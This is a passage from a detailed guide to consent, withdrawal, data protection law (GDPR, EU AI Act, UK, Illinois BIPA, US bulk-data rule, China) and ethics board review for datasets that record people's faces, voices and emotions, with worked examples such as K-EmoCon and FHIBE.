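Dynamic consent lets participants change their choices later, usually through a website. Andrews and colleagues report that projects have run such platforms successfully, with options to accept everything, decide case by case or opt in to particular uses. This suits emotion recordings, since a 20-year-old who doesn't mind a clip of herself losing an argument may mind it later, when she is a teacher or a politician. But someone has to pay for the website for as long as the data exist, and participants have to keep reading the project's messages. The team also has to keep contact details that it can link to the recordings, which is a privacy risk.

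Andrews and colleagues also suggest having a board or charitable trust of representative participants decide on new uses. This requires less of each participant, but the board may approve a use that some of them would have refused. Under any scheme, Andrews and colleagues want people to have at least a simple way to revoke consent. They cite the UK data protection regulator's advice that people without good internet access should have a way to do this too.

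### What a separate choice costs

Letting participants refuse the release of their recordings reduces the data a team can share. For K-EmoCon, KAIST's ethics board approved a consent form that covered the study's purpose and procedure, the types of data, payment and the protection of private data. Participants received the form in a ten-minute slot on arrival. The team asked for two written consents, a mandatory one to take part and an optional one to disclose the footage, including face and voice. People could refuse the second without any disadvantage. Of the 32 participants, 21 agreed to disclosure. Park and colleagues kept the emotion ratings and sensor data of the 11 who refused but left out their videos.

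When two people are recorded together, one person's refusal also makes the partner's recording unusable for studying how they react to each other. In K-EmoCon, 21 of 32 participants agreed, a rate of 0.656. If partners decide independently, the probability that both agree is 0.656², or about 0.43, so about 7 of the 16 pairs should be complete. About 7 more would have one consenting partner, and about 2 would have none.

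Park and colleagues report 21 released videos but do not list whose they are, so the paper does not give the number of complete pairs. It must be between 5 and 10. If each of the 16 debates had at least one consenting partner, 5 debates would have two. If consenting people were paired with each other as often as possible, they would make 10 pairs with one person left over. The estimate of 7 falls within this range, but the range is too wide to test whether partners decided independently. Anyone with access to the dataset could count the pairs, because it includes a file listing the available recordings for each participant.

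K-EmoCon matched partners at random. Friends and couples probably make the same choice more often, so the same number of refusals would leave more pairs in which both people agreed. A team planning to record strangers can estimate how many sessions it needs by assuming that partners decide independently.

| People who agree to release | Complete pairs | Pairs to record for 100 complete ones |
|---|---|---|
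| 50% | 25% | 400 |
| 65.6% (K-EmoCon) | 43% | about 232 |
| 80% | 64% | about 156 |
| 90% | 81% | about 123 |

It is unclear whether the audio in K-EmoCon matches what participants agreed to. Park and colleagues write that the optional consent covered voices as well as faces, but they list audio of both speakers in all 16 debates as part of the dataset. Eleven people refused that consent, and with two speakers per debate, they must have taken part in at least 6 debates. The paper does not make clear whether the form treated audio on its own differently from video or the release includes the voices of people who declined. Researchers who plan to use the audio should ask the team first.

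Purdue University's *MOCAS* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lost a similar share of its participants. It recorded 30 students and staff as they watched live video from patrol robots and clicked on suspicious objects, then rated their workload and emotions. The dataset includes only 21 of them (70%), "based on their permissions", with faces blurred where those permissions required it. The consent form covered publication of the dataset and related research, and outside researchers must accept a licence to use the data. K-EmoCon could keep some data from people who refused to release their video, whereas MOCAS left nine people out altogether. Both samples are small and come from universities, so a release rate of about two in three is only a rough guide to what other teams should expect.

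People who refuse may differ from those who agree. Someone who got flustered on camera has more reason to refuse, so a released dataset could be calmer than the sessions were. This is rarely possible to check, but K-EmoCon allows it because it has emotion ratings for all 32 participants, including those who refused. In MMME, all 75 participants agreed to the use of their likeness, which would be surprising if they could refuse and still take part. Agreement may have been a condition of taking part, but Ma and colleagues do not say.

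### Understanding the form and being free to refuse

Universities give plenty of advice on clear wording. UC Santa Barbara's *Classroom Project Interview with Audio/Video Recording Consent Form* comes with tips to address the reader as "you", write for adults at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13 or 14), and avoid guarantees of confidentiality. Clear wording makes understanding more likely, but a team can only find out whether participants understood by checking.

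*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a Sony dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, collected through outside vendors. All the materials were in English, and before starting, participants had to pass a short English test by getting two of three multiple-choice questions right. One sample question asks for a word similar in meaning to "significant". The test screens out people who could not read the form at all, but it does not show whether the rest understood the risks described in the form, which included deepfakes (convincing fake images or videos) and catfishing, where someone uses their photographs to pose as another person online. A better check would ask people to explain in their own words who will be able to see them and what those viewers might do.

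K-EmoCon's participants decided whether to allow disclosure before the debate, when they could not know how they would come across. They could have made a better decision afterwards, once they had watched the footage to rate it. San Francisco State University accepts permission only from people who have not yet started the study. A team can follow that rule and still ask again after the session, as long as the second answer can only restrict the permission already given. This second chance matters most for people who were insulted or unknowingly dealt with a hidden operator during the study, but it would help anyone.

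Payment makes it harder to judge whether people are free to refuse. FHIBE's participants received a median of 12 times the local minimum wage for their time, and 71.5% of the images came from lower-middle-income countries. Low pay would exploit people, but Andrews and colleagues warn that payment can also be an inducement for those who take part out of economic need. To reduce pressure, Xiang and colleagues told vendors not to pay people for recruiting others. They also barred vendors from helping participants sign up, except with technical problems, so that nobody would hurry them past the consent form. As a result, participants with questions had to write to a contact address rather than ask someone in person.

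When a guardian signs for a child or an adult, Andrews and colleagues recommend also asking the person, in language they can follow, and leaving them out if they are unwilling, whatever the guardian wants. Andrews and colleagues treat vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on the situation, so even a healthy adult student can be vulnerable if the researcher also marks their exams.

A signed consent form doesn't prove who signed it. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 photographs from 1,718 people because of signs that the person in the picture might not have submitted it. In a random sample of 400 of the remaining people, they found 14 online and removed them, and they estimate that about 3.5% of the others were also suspicious. They had already excluded 5,855 of the 28,703 images collected, about one in five, over problems with consent or copyright forms. Kyutai guards against impostors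 by having volunteers read random sentences aloud and checking that the voice matches the main recording. A team that records people in person can watch them sign.

### Withdrawing at each stage

Participants can withdraw during a session by stopping it. K-EmoCon's participants could end the data collection at any time, and UC San Diego's audiotape form gives people the right to have the tape stopped or part of it erased. The form's opening seems to allow erasure at any time, but its last line mentions only requests made during the recording, so a participant and a researcher could reasonably disagree about a request made the next morning. Consent forms would be clearer if they stated what happens to the minutes already recorded when someone stops, and whether that person still gets paid.

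The team can delete all of a participant's data between the session and the release, while it controls the copies. There may be more copies than the participant expects, including the raw video, sound track, cropped faces, transcript, sensor readings, ratings and any files the vendor or annotators hold. K-EmoCon's five outside raters worked remotely with the footage, so the team would have to contact each of them. The team also has to know which files belong to which participant. Destroying the list that links names to participant numbers protects people's privacy but removes the quickest way to find their data. The form should give the planned release date as the last day the team can promise to delete everything.

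Once a dataset is released, other people hold copies of it, so Sony has a procedure for deleting data at this stage, which Hutiri and Hoag describe. Participants can ask by email, through the website or in another way for some or all of their data to be deleted. Staff check the person's identity, upload a new version of the dataset without the images, and email every user with an instruction to delete the old one. Sony can reach these users because they must register with a name, organisation, email address and intended use before downloading anything. It promises to handle requests within 30 days for as long as the dataset is available, and participants keep their pay.

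Where possible, Sony replaces a withdrawn photograph with one of a person who has the same pronouns, age group and regional ancestry, so that withdrawals do not unbalance the dataset. It keeps each person's data for at most 20 years.

Photographs for FHIBE cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000, for a total of roughly $74 per released image. That excludes the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, and of the staff who will answer requests in future years. A university group whose grant ends after three years would struggle to pay for a system like this, but it could still keep a list of users and a working email address.

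Kyutai plans to publish its voices on open platforms, where it has less control. It promises to delete a withdrawn voice from its own database and from the public dataset, and its rules require users to check regularly for updates so that they learn of withdrawals. It says it cannot guarantee that people who already have a copy will stop using it. Sony writes to its users instead, so its requests probably reach more of them. Both organisations still depend on users' honesty, because someone could keep an old copy without anyone noticing.

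An opt-out does little for people who never agreed to be in a dataset, since they may not know they are in it. Andrews and colleagues give the example of FFHQ, a collection of faces gathered without consent, from which people can ask to be removed. Emotion datasets cut from YouTube videos and podcasts have the same problem.

Deleting a recording does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Training mixes each person's contribution with everyone else's, so there is no separate part to cut out. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that person's data, which is expensive and needs the cooperation of the model's owner. Sony told FHIBE's participants that revoking consent could not affect software or publications that others had already derived from their data. Sony reduced the problem beforehand by forbidding most training on the dataset.

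Kyutai promises to delete recordings and embeddings but makes no promise about models it has already trained on them. Deleting a voice embedding removes a ready-made way to imitate the speaker, but anyone with a copy of the recording can compute a new one. An honest consent form for a training dataset would state beside the signature that withdrawal stops only future use.

### The partner's half of a conversation

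When one person withdraws from a recorded conversation, the other person's data are affected too. In FHIBE, 623 photographs show two participants, each of whom had to sign a consent form. If either revokes consent, Sony removes the relevant images, so the dataset presumably loses those images of the other person as well.

It is easier to remove one person from a recorded conversation than from a photograph, but some of the data is shared. K-EmoCon filmed each debater with a separate phone, so a team could delete one video and keep the other. But both phones were on the same table and probably picked up both voices, so someone would have to mute the withdrawn debater in the remaining video. The team would also have to decide whether to delete the opponent's ratings of that person, which are the opponent's work but describe the feelings of someone who has withdrawn.

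The remaining half may also give away what the other person said. If someone answers a prompt about unfair criticism and the partner replies, "Your boss said that in front of everyone?", deleting the speaker's lines does not remove the story. For personal conversations, especially between people who know each other, it seems safer to delete the whole exchange. For a debate between strangers on a set topic, keeping the partner's half may be fair if the team removes the other person's voice, face and personal details. Either way, both people should know the rule before they start, because it determines whether one person's withdrawal can also erase the other's hour of work. If 5% of people withdraw, independently of their partners, almost 10% of conversations lose at least one side.

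## What the law requires for recordings of faces, voices and feelings

A recording can be unlawful even if the participant signed a consent form. Data protection law can invalidate the consent, give participants rights not listed on the form, and restrict where the team may send the files. Which law applies depends mainly on where the team and its participants are, so a project with partners abroad usually has to follow several sets of rules.

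### When Europe treats a face as biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. This includes videos of faces and, in practice, voice recordings. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that data with codes in place of names may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A laboratory that receives only emotion ratings labelled with participant numbers may be in that position, but one that receives the videos may be able to identify people from their faces.

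The GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, such as data about health, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Biometric data belong to these categories only when someone uses them to identify a person uniquely. The GDPR defines biometric data as data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Ordinary footage has not gone through that processing, so a video of a face is personal data but not, by itself, special-category biometric data.

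A team that recorded the student who smiled when her opponent interrupted her would soon hold several files about her, and the GDPR does not treat them all the same way.

| File | Personal data? | Biometric data of the protected kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Video of her face | Yes | No, unless someone runs face recognition on it |
| Numbers from a face-recognition network such as FaceNet | Yes | Yes if the team uses them to recognise her, disputable otherwise |
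| Position of her lip corners in each frame | Yes, while the team can link it to her | Normally not, since many faces give similar values |
| Transcript | Yes, while the team can link it to her | No, but it may reveal her political opinions |

The FaceNet numbers are the hard case, because FaceNet is designed to tell people apart but the team behind a dataset like Hume-DaiKon may only want to study conversation. Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers special categories of data, arguably does not apply to that use. Relying on that argument would be unwise, because anyone who obtains the file can use the numbers to find the student in other footage. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) for public comment in April. The EDPB asks for particular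 caution with biometric data and suggests ethical approval, narrow limits on purpose, and access only through secure computing environments.

Emotions are not a special category of data, but recordings of emotions often include data that fall into one. A debate about refugees can reveal political opinions, though a debater who argues an assigned side reveals less. Screening questions about anxiety produce health data. Recording romantic partners together can reveal their sexual orientation, and the EU's highest court held in 2022 that even publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal this. The EDPB also counts sensitive information that others could deduce, so most teams should plan to handle special category data from the start.

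### Consent and its alternatives under the GDPR

A team needs a legal basis for using any personal data, and a further exception for special categories. Explicit consent can serve as both. But consent to take part in a study, which ethics rules usually require, is different from consent to the use of personal data. Researchers may put both on one form if participants can clearly tell them apart. The EDPB says complex or sensitive projects may need a separate form. UC San Diego's single page with one signature would have trouble meeting this standard in Europe.

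The alternatives to consent are a task in the public interest, which needs a basis in EU or national law, and a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the participant's own interests. Finland and Sweden, for example, have laws that let universities use the public-interest basis. Private companies can rely on legitimate interest, including for commercial research. Special categories of data still need explicit consent, a law that permits their use for research, or one of a few other exceptions.

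The legal basis affects what participants can do later. They can withdraw consent for any reason. If the basis is public interest, they can object because of their particular situation, but the team may refuse if the work is necessary for a public-interest task. A university that wants to keep its dataset intact may therefore prefer public interest, but consent fits better for footage that will leave the university. The EDPB says that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only with the person's consent or in certain fields, such as political science research on politicians.

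Consent is also invalid if it isn't freely given. The EDPB advises against relying on it if there is any doubt about an imbalance of power, as there may be with pupils or unemployed people. Payment that covers lost earnings normally causes no problem, but payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income may. egoEMOTION's 30 Swiss francs would clearly be acceptable. FHIBE's much higher fees deserve a closer look, although a single payment for a short task may still be small compared with a year's income.

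Participants can give broad consent, but the European Data Protection Board considers "scientific research" too vague a purpose. It asks researchers to name a field, such as cancer medicine, or an expected result. For an emotion dataset, "research on how people show emotion in conversation" is probably specific enough. The team should then publish details of each new project, offer participants a way to receive news, and consider a time limit or an oversight body. If a project goes beyond what participants could reasonably expect, the team has to ask for their consent again.

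### What counts as research, and when a team may refuse to delete

Several GDPR rules are looser for scientific research, including how long a team may keep data and whether it may use them for a new purpose. The EDPB's plain-language summary, *Scientific research* (2026), says that only genuinely scientific activities benefit. The guidelines list six signs of this: a systematic method, adherence to ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, an aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. An activity that shows all six counts as scientific research unless there is reason to think otherwise. If any are missing, the team has to justify calling it scientific research.

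Companies' work can qualify as scientific research even if they intend to profit from it. One of the EDPB's examples that qualifies is a start-up that studies bias in AI models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes the results. A shop that analyses its customers to improve its marketing does not qualify. By this test, Seamless Interaction has a good claim because Meta described it in a paper and released it to outsiders. The claim would be weak for a company that records actors for a secret product.

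The GDPR lets researchers use special-category data from online footage if the person has "manifestly made public" that data, but the EDPB interprets this exception strictly. A video blogger's own post may qualify if the platform required an active choice to make it public, but a clip of the same person posted by a friend would not. Even when the exception applies, researchers need a legal basis and normally have to inform the people in the videos, unless that would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's example, researchers studying social media users contacted them through the platform and gave them the chance to object. It would be hard to argue that messaging the roughly 1,000 YouTube speakers in a dataset like CMU-MOSEI was impossible.

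When a participant withdraws consent and asks for deletion, the team must delete the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. Use of the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. A research exception applies only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB says research on a large dataset can usually continue after a deletion, but a team with a small dataset, in which each person matters a lot, has a better case for refusing. This could work out badly for emotion recordings, because a company with 4,000 participants would nearly always have to delete, while a team with recordings of ten speakers, whose faces researchers have studied for years, might be able to refuse. A team that expects to use the exception has to tell participants in advance, so its consent form should not promise unconditional deletion.

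### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would narrow the definition of personal data. Another, which Wyber (2026) discusses in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, would add the GDPR's first definition of scientific research. According to the law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, the proposal would also treat further use of data for research as automatically compatible with the original purpose. The EDPB already presumes this compatibility, so the effect on reuse would be modest.

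The member states resisted the largest changes. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, dropped both new definitions, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October the Council announced an agreed position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), which keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments there (*Ranking*, 2026). Negotiations between the two cannot start until Parliament settles its position, so researchers in December 2026 still work under the unamended GDPR.

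### The AI Act: rules for software, with consequences for datasets

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models, so recording people and selling the recordings do not by themselves fall under it. But it affects dataset makers because it limits what their buyers can build.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of "biometric data" is wider than the GDPR's because the data need not make the person identifiable. Faces, voices and heart rates count as biometric data, but text does not. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, by the law firm CMS, lists inferring emotions from written text among the uses outside the ban described below. If a developer trained one system to infer emotions from K-EmoCon's audio and another to infer them from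 its transcripts, only the first would be an emotion recognition system under the Act.

Recital 18 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX (2024), covers emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and contempt. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and also the mere detection of a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer emotion. A system trained on InCarEmo's clips to recognise anger in drivers would therefore count as emotion recognition, but one trained to recognise tiredness would not. For BP4D's ice-water recordings, the classification depends on whether they are labelled as pain or fear.

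Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 bases the ban on the power that employers and schools hold over the people they would monitor. The ban covers both selling and using such systems for that purpose. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban.

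Other uses remain legal. For example, a call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, but not its agents'. Call recordings are awkward as training data because they contain both voices, but the ban applies to using software to track the agent's emotions, not to the recording itself. The Commission interprets the workplace to include recruiting, so software that scores a job applicant's face for enthusiasm breaks the ban.

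Emotion recognition outside those settings is "high-risk", so developers have duties on testing, documentation and the quality of training data. They must document where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Developers will need the dataset's maker to supply this information, so a set of clips without consent records may become hard to sell. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards that developers need were late, and legislators amended the Act in July with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Before negotiating the amendment, Parliament and the Council had both proposed 2 December 2027 for systems of this type.

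The same regulation widens the permission to process special-category data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission now covers developers of any AI system and organisations that use one, if the processing is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. A company could use it to check whether its emotion recogniser mistakes the neutral expressions of one ethnic group for anger. It does not cover collecting sensitive data for ordinary training.

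The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. eucrim reports that the Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. A laboratory may train an emotion recogniser on recordings of its students and publish the error rates, but if the university then installs the software in lecture halls to measure boredom, the ban applies.

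### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. The Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. This includes technological development that meets the same test. Only public health studies must also be in the public interest.

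This is a looser test than the EDPB's six signs, and an emotion-AI company that keeps its results secret has a better chance of passing it. The Act's safeguards still exclude processing that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, which could affect a team that wants to circulate a recognisable clip of a participant crying.

The Act also writes broad consent into law. People may consent to an area of research if researchers cannot fully identify the purposes at the time and if asking this way meets recognised ethical standards. Where the purposes allow, participants must be able to consent to only part of the research. This gives some legal backing to tiered consent, which elsewhere is mostly just good practice.

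### The United States: Illinois and the rule on bulk data

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The state law that most affects face and voice datasets is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, because it lets individuals sue. It covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry but excludes photographs, so, as in Europe, legal obligations for images of faces generally begin when someone measures the face. Courts disagree about whether the Act covers face measurements that can't be used to identify a person. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court ruled that it doesn't.

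A private organisation that collects such data must first tell people in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once the original purpose is met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the organisation, whichever comes first. A dataset therefore could not keep face templates for the 20 years that Sony allows for FHIBE's photographs. The Act also forbids organisations from selling or otherwise profiting from biometric identifiers, even with consent. A company can perhaps sell its videos, but selling the face templates with them is a serious risk.

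Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual harm if greater, plus legal fees. For 60 participants, that is between $60,000 and $300,000. The total could once have been far larger, because in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a new claim arose with each scan, in a case about fingerprint readers used by workers at the restaurant chain White Castle. Software that measures a face three times a second would take about 8,500 measurements in a 47-minute conversation, the average length in Hume-DaiKon. Applied literally, the ruling would have put damages at $8.5 million per speaker, at $1,000 per measurement. An amendment in August 2024 limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method.

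Public universities in Illinois are exempt from the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act because they are state bodies. Federal judges have also dismissed claims against private universities, including DePaul, because the Act exempts financial institutions covered by a federal banking law, and universities that handle student loans can qualify. Technology companies don't have these exemptions. In 2019, IBM released face measurements from about a million online photographs to help make face recognition fairer, and two Illinois residents then sued IBM and companies that had downloaded the dataset. In 2022, a judge in Washington State ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because their use of the data had too little connection to Illinois, not because the data was meant for research or to improve fairness.

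A newer federal rule, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), prohibits or restricts certain transactions that would give "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. Most of the rule took effect in April 2025, and it was still in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations, after an update in July 2026.

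For biometric identifiers, "bulk" means data on more than 1,000 US persons within 12 months, counting all transactions with the same recipient, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 202.205*. The rule applies even if the data are anonymised or encrypted, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 202.206* (2025). K-EmoCon's 32 speakers would be far below the threshold even if they were all US persons. Seamless Interaction, with 4,284 people recorded in US cities, is far above it.

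Some transfers of data on more than 1,000 people are still legal. The rule defines biometric identifiers as characteristics used to recognise or verify identity, so a file of face templates fits the definition more clearly than ordinary video does. The rule prohibits selling or licensing such data to recipients in those countries, and similar commercial deals, but it generally does not prohibit research partners from sharing data without payment. It has exemptions for work under federal grants and contracts and for some clinical studies. A US company that licenses bulk data to a buyer in, for example, France must also have the buyer agree not to pass the data on to a country of concern. A team with more than 1,000 American participants should get legal advice before it charges anyone for access.

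### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric identification data as sensitive, along with health data and all data on children under 14. An organisation needs a specific purpose and the person's "separate consent", meaning consent to that particular use rather than to general terms. It must also tell the person why the data are necessary and how their use affects them, and it must assess the impact beforehand. Unlike the GDPR, the law has no general set of looser rules for research. It applies to anyone who handles personal information inside China, wherever the people in the recordings live.

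China's facial recognition rules, which took effect in June 2025, add duties such as offering another way to prove identity. They exempt facial recognition used in China for developing the technology and training algorithms. A laboratory that trains a model on participants' faces may be exempt, but one that uses facial recognition to check people in at the door is not. The 2021 law still applies to both.

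China's 2024 rules generally require a government-written standard contract or a certification to export sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 people in a year. This applies to research teams however few people their data cover. Above 10,000 people, the authorities have to carry out a security assessment. Data that came from abroad are exempt if the organisation processes them in China and sends them back without adding personal information from China.

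### A worked case: 60 participants, an American cloud and a Chinese laboratory

Suppose a university in the EU records 60 people in 30 refugee debates, stores the video with a US cloud provider and shares it with a laboratory in China that studies facial expression.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Planning | A legal basis, a written assessment of the risks, an ethics board's approval where the rules demand it, and an agreement on who answers for what |
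| Informing participants | The purpose, the names or types of recipients, the countries involved, the storage period and the participant's rights |
| Recording | Explicit consent to the use of political opinions and other sensitive data, distinct from consent to take part |
| Storing with the US provider | A contract that limits the provider to the university's instructions, and a lawful route for any transfer to the United States |
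| Sending video to China | Standard contractual clauses, an assessment of Chinese law, and extra protection if the assessment finds a gap |
| Work in the Chinese laboratory | Separate consent and an impact assessment under Chinese law |
| Sending results back | Nothing extra for results on the 60 Europeans; a Chinese standard contract or certification if the laboratory adds sensitive data on local participants |
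| Withdrawal | Deletion by the university, the provider and the laboratory |

The university first has to work out each organisation's role. A cloud provider that only stores files is a "processor", which acts on the university's instructions. The laboratory is also a processor if it labels the clips exactly as instructed. If it helped design the study, the EDPB would normally treat it as a joint controller, which shares responsibility with the university. If it uses the videos for a study of its own, it is responsible for that study. Research partners rarely keep to their instructions for long, so the agreement should also cover what the laboratory is likely to want to do later.

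The GDPR requires a risk assessment, called a data protection impact assessment, when a project is likely to pose a high risk. This project involves only sixty people, but it combines sensitive data, judgements about people's feelings and a transfer to China, so the university should do an assessment anyway. It would also help to answer an ethics board's questions.

Sending data to the American provider is easier. Since July 2023, EU organisations have been able to send personal data to US companies certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Because the EU's highest court struck down two earlier schemes, in 2015 and 2020, the university would be wise to also sign standard contractual clauses, the European Commission's contract terms for exporting data, with the provider. Storing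 the data in Frankfurt or Dublin reduces the risk but does not remove it, since US law can oblige an American company to hand over data it stores abroad.

China has no such scheme, so the university needs the standard clauses from the start and has to judge whether Chinese law lets the laboratory keep the promises in them. A signed contract does not stop the Chinese authorities from demanding the files. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European users' data had equivalent protection when its staff in China viewed it remotely. The same reasoning covers a laboratory in China that streams 60 videos from a European server without downloading them.

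Other routes are weaker or so far unavailable. Participants can explicitly consent to a transfer after the university has explained the risks, but regulators accept this only for occasional transfers. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) approved the first European data protection seal that can serve as a basis for transfers, but it would help only if the laboratory obtained it.

The best solution may be for the university to keep the video. If the laboratory needs only the movement of lips and brows, the university can compute those values and send them under codes, without the video or the key to the codes. If the laboratory needs the video to train a model, it can send its training code to the university, which runs it and returns the trained model after checking that the model does not reveal individual participants. Under the GDPR, researchers should also use identifiable data only where the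 work strictly needs them, so the university should consider these options before signing an agreement.

If the university does send the video, its consent form should name the laboratory, the country and the purpose, and ask separately for consent to the transfer. This helps the university meet its GDPR duty to inform participants, and gives the laboratory a better basis for the separate consent that Chinese law requires. Participants who refuse the transfer can still take part, and their recordings stay in Europe.

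The American rules have little bearing on this case. The Justice Department's rule protects data on US persons, and a few American exchange students would not bring the university near its threshold of 1,000 people. Illinois's law would matter only if part of the work happened there. The EU's AI Act does not restrict the recording, and its research exemption covers the laboratory's experiments. The Act would apply if either partner put a finished emotion recogniser on the EU market.

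Three months after the session, one of the debaters writes to withdraw consent. The university has to delete every file from her part of the debate and ask the cloud provider to clear its backups. With 60 participants, it would struggle to refuse on the grounds that losing one makes the research impossible. It also has to tell the laboratory, unless that proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The university passes on her request under its contract with the laboratory, so it should have included a deadline for deletion in that contract before sending the first file.

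## Ethical review before recording starts

A university that wants to film 60 people debating refugee policy usually needs an ethics board's approval before it invites participants. In the United States, the board must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board can approve a study, ask for changes, refuse it, or stop it after it has begun.

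### What a board reads and asks

Board members rarely watch a session. They judge it from documents, so the team has to submit everything that participants will read or hear. For the refugee debates, the questions might look like this.

| Document | What the board is likely to ask |
|---|---|
| Study plan | Why does the team need video as well as sound, and why 60 people? |
| Debate topics and moderator's script | What will the moderator do if someone cries or turns abusive? |
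| Recruitment notice | Will lecturers be inviting students whose exams they mark? |
| Information sheet and consent form | Could a first-year student explain afterwards who will see the video? |
| Debriefing script | What has the team concealed, and when do participants find out? |
| Data plan | Who holds the files, in which country and until when? |
| Draft terms for later users | Can a company get the video, and what may it do with it? |

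Ethics committee members may know interviews and questionnaires better than machine learning. If a dataset is described as containing "facial features but no names", they may not realise that the features can still be used to identify people, so the research team should explain this without being asked.

The documents should cover small risks too. *Headset* (2024) describes a dataset of faces partly covered by virtual-reality headsets. An ethics committee for Finland's Tampere region approved the dataset. Volunteers received a consent form, safety training material and an information sheet that mentioned the discomfort of wearing a headset or posing expressions.

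Boards also look at how researchers ask for consent. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports that Indiana University's board approved one protocol for a database of families willing to take part in research and another for the experiment and its consent procedure. The researchers explained the study to parents, told them they could review the video and have any of it deleted, and then left them alone to decide, which removed the pressure of a researcher waiting for a signature.

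Boards seldom refuse a proposal outright. They usually ask for changes, mostly to the consent form. A team recording emotion can expect objections to a promise of anonymity, which is impossible to keep with video, to a single signature covering both the session and the release of the recordings, or to a distress plan that doesn't name someone trained to help. Fixing these problems before submitting saves a round of review.

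Approval covers the study as described, so the team must get any change approved before making it, unless participants are in immediate danger. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that tracked Korean students' moods through their phones in three yearly waves. The project began logging keystrokes in the second wave and added eight emotion questions in the third. Both are typical of the changes a board needs to review, and the keystroke logging affects privacy much more than the questions do.

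Researchers also have to report unexpected problems, such as a participant fainting or a laptop being stolen. American boards traditionally renewed each approval every year, but since 2019 federal rules have generally not required this for low-risk studies or for any study that has moved on to analysing its data. The board may therefore have stopped reviewing a study before people outside the project start downloading its dataset.

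### When American researchers can skip full review

The main US rules, called the Common Rule (45 CFR Part 46), apply to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities hold all their research to similar standards. The full ethics committee discusses riskier studies at a meeting. A single experienced member can approve a study by "expedited" review if it poses no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine medical check-up, and fits a published list. The list includes voice and video recordings made for research. Some studies are exempt from both kinds of review.

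The exemption most useful for emotion recordings covers "benign behavioural interventions" with adults who agree in advance, if the researchers collect only spoken or written answers and audiovisual recordings. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to do lasting harm, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that people will find it offensive or embarrassing.

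The study must also meet one of three privacy conditions: the researchers record nothing that readily identifies the participants; a leak could not reasonably damage participants' reputation, job prospects, finances or legal position; or the board carries out a limited review of how the team protects the data. Video of faces rarely meets the first condition. The table applies these rules to sessions like those described earlier, though some boards would be stricter.

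| Session | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adults watch cheerful clips while a camera films their faces | Exempt | Brief, harmless and agreed in advance |
| The same session with a heart-rate sensor | Expedited | The exemption does not extend to body sensors |
| Two students debate refugee policy and the team releases the video | Exempt after limited review, or expedited | A clip could embarrass someone recognisable |
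| Adults watch a racist killing | Expedited or full | Some viewers will probably find it offensive |
| Ice water, insults or a hostile interview panel | Expedited or full | Pain and humiliation rule out the exemption |
| Children in any of these sessions | Expedited or full | The exemption covers only adults |

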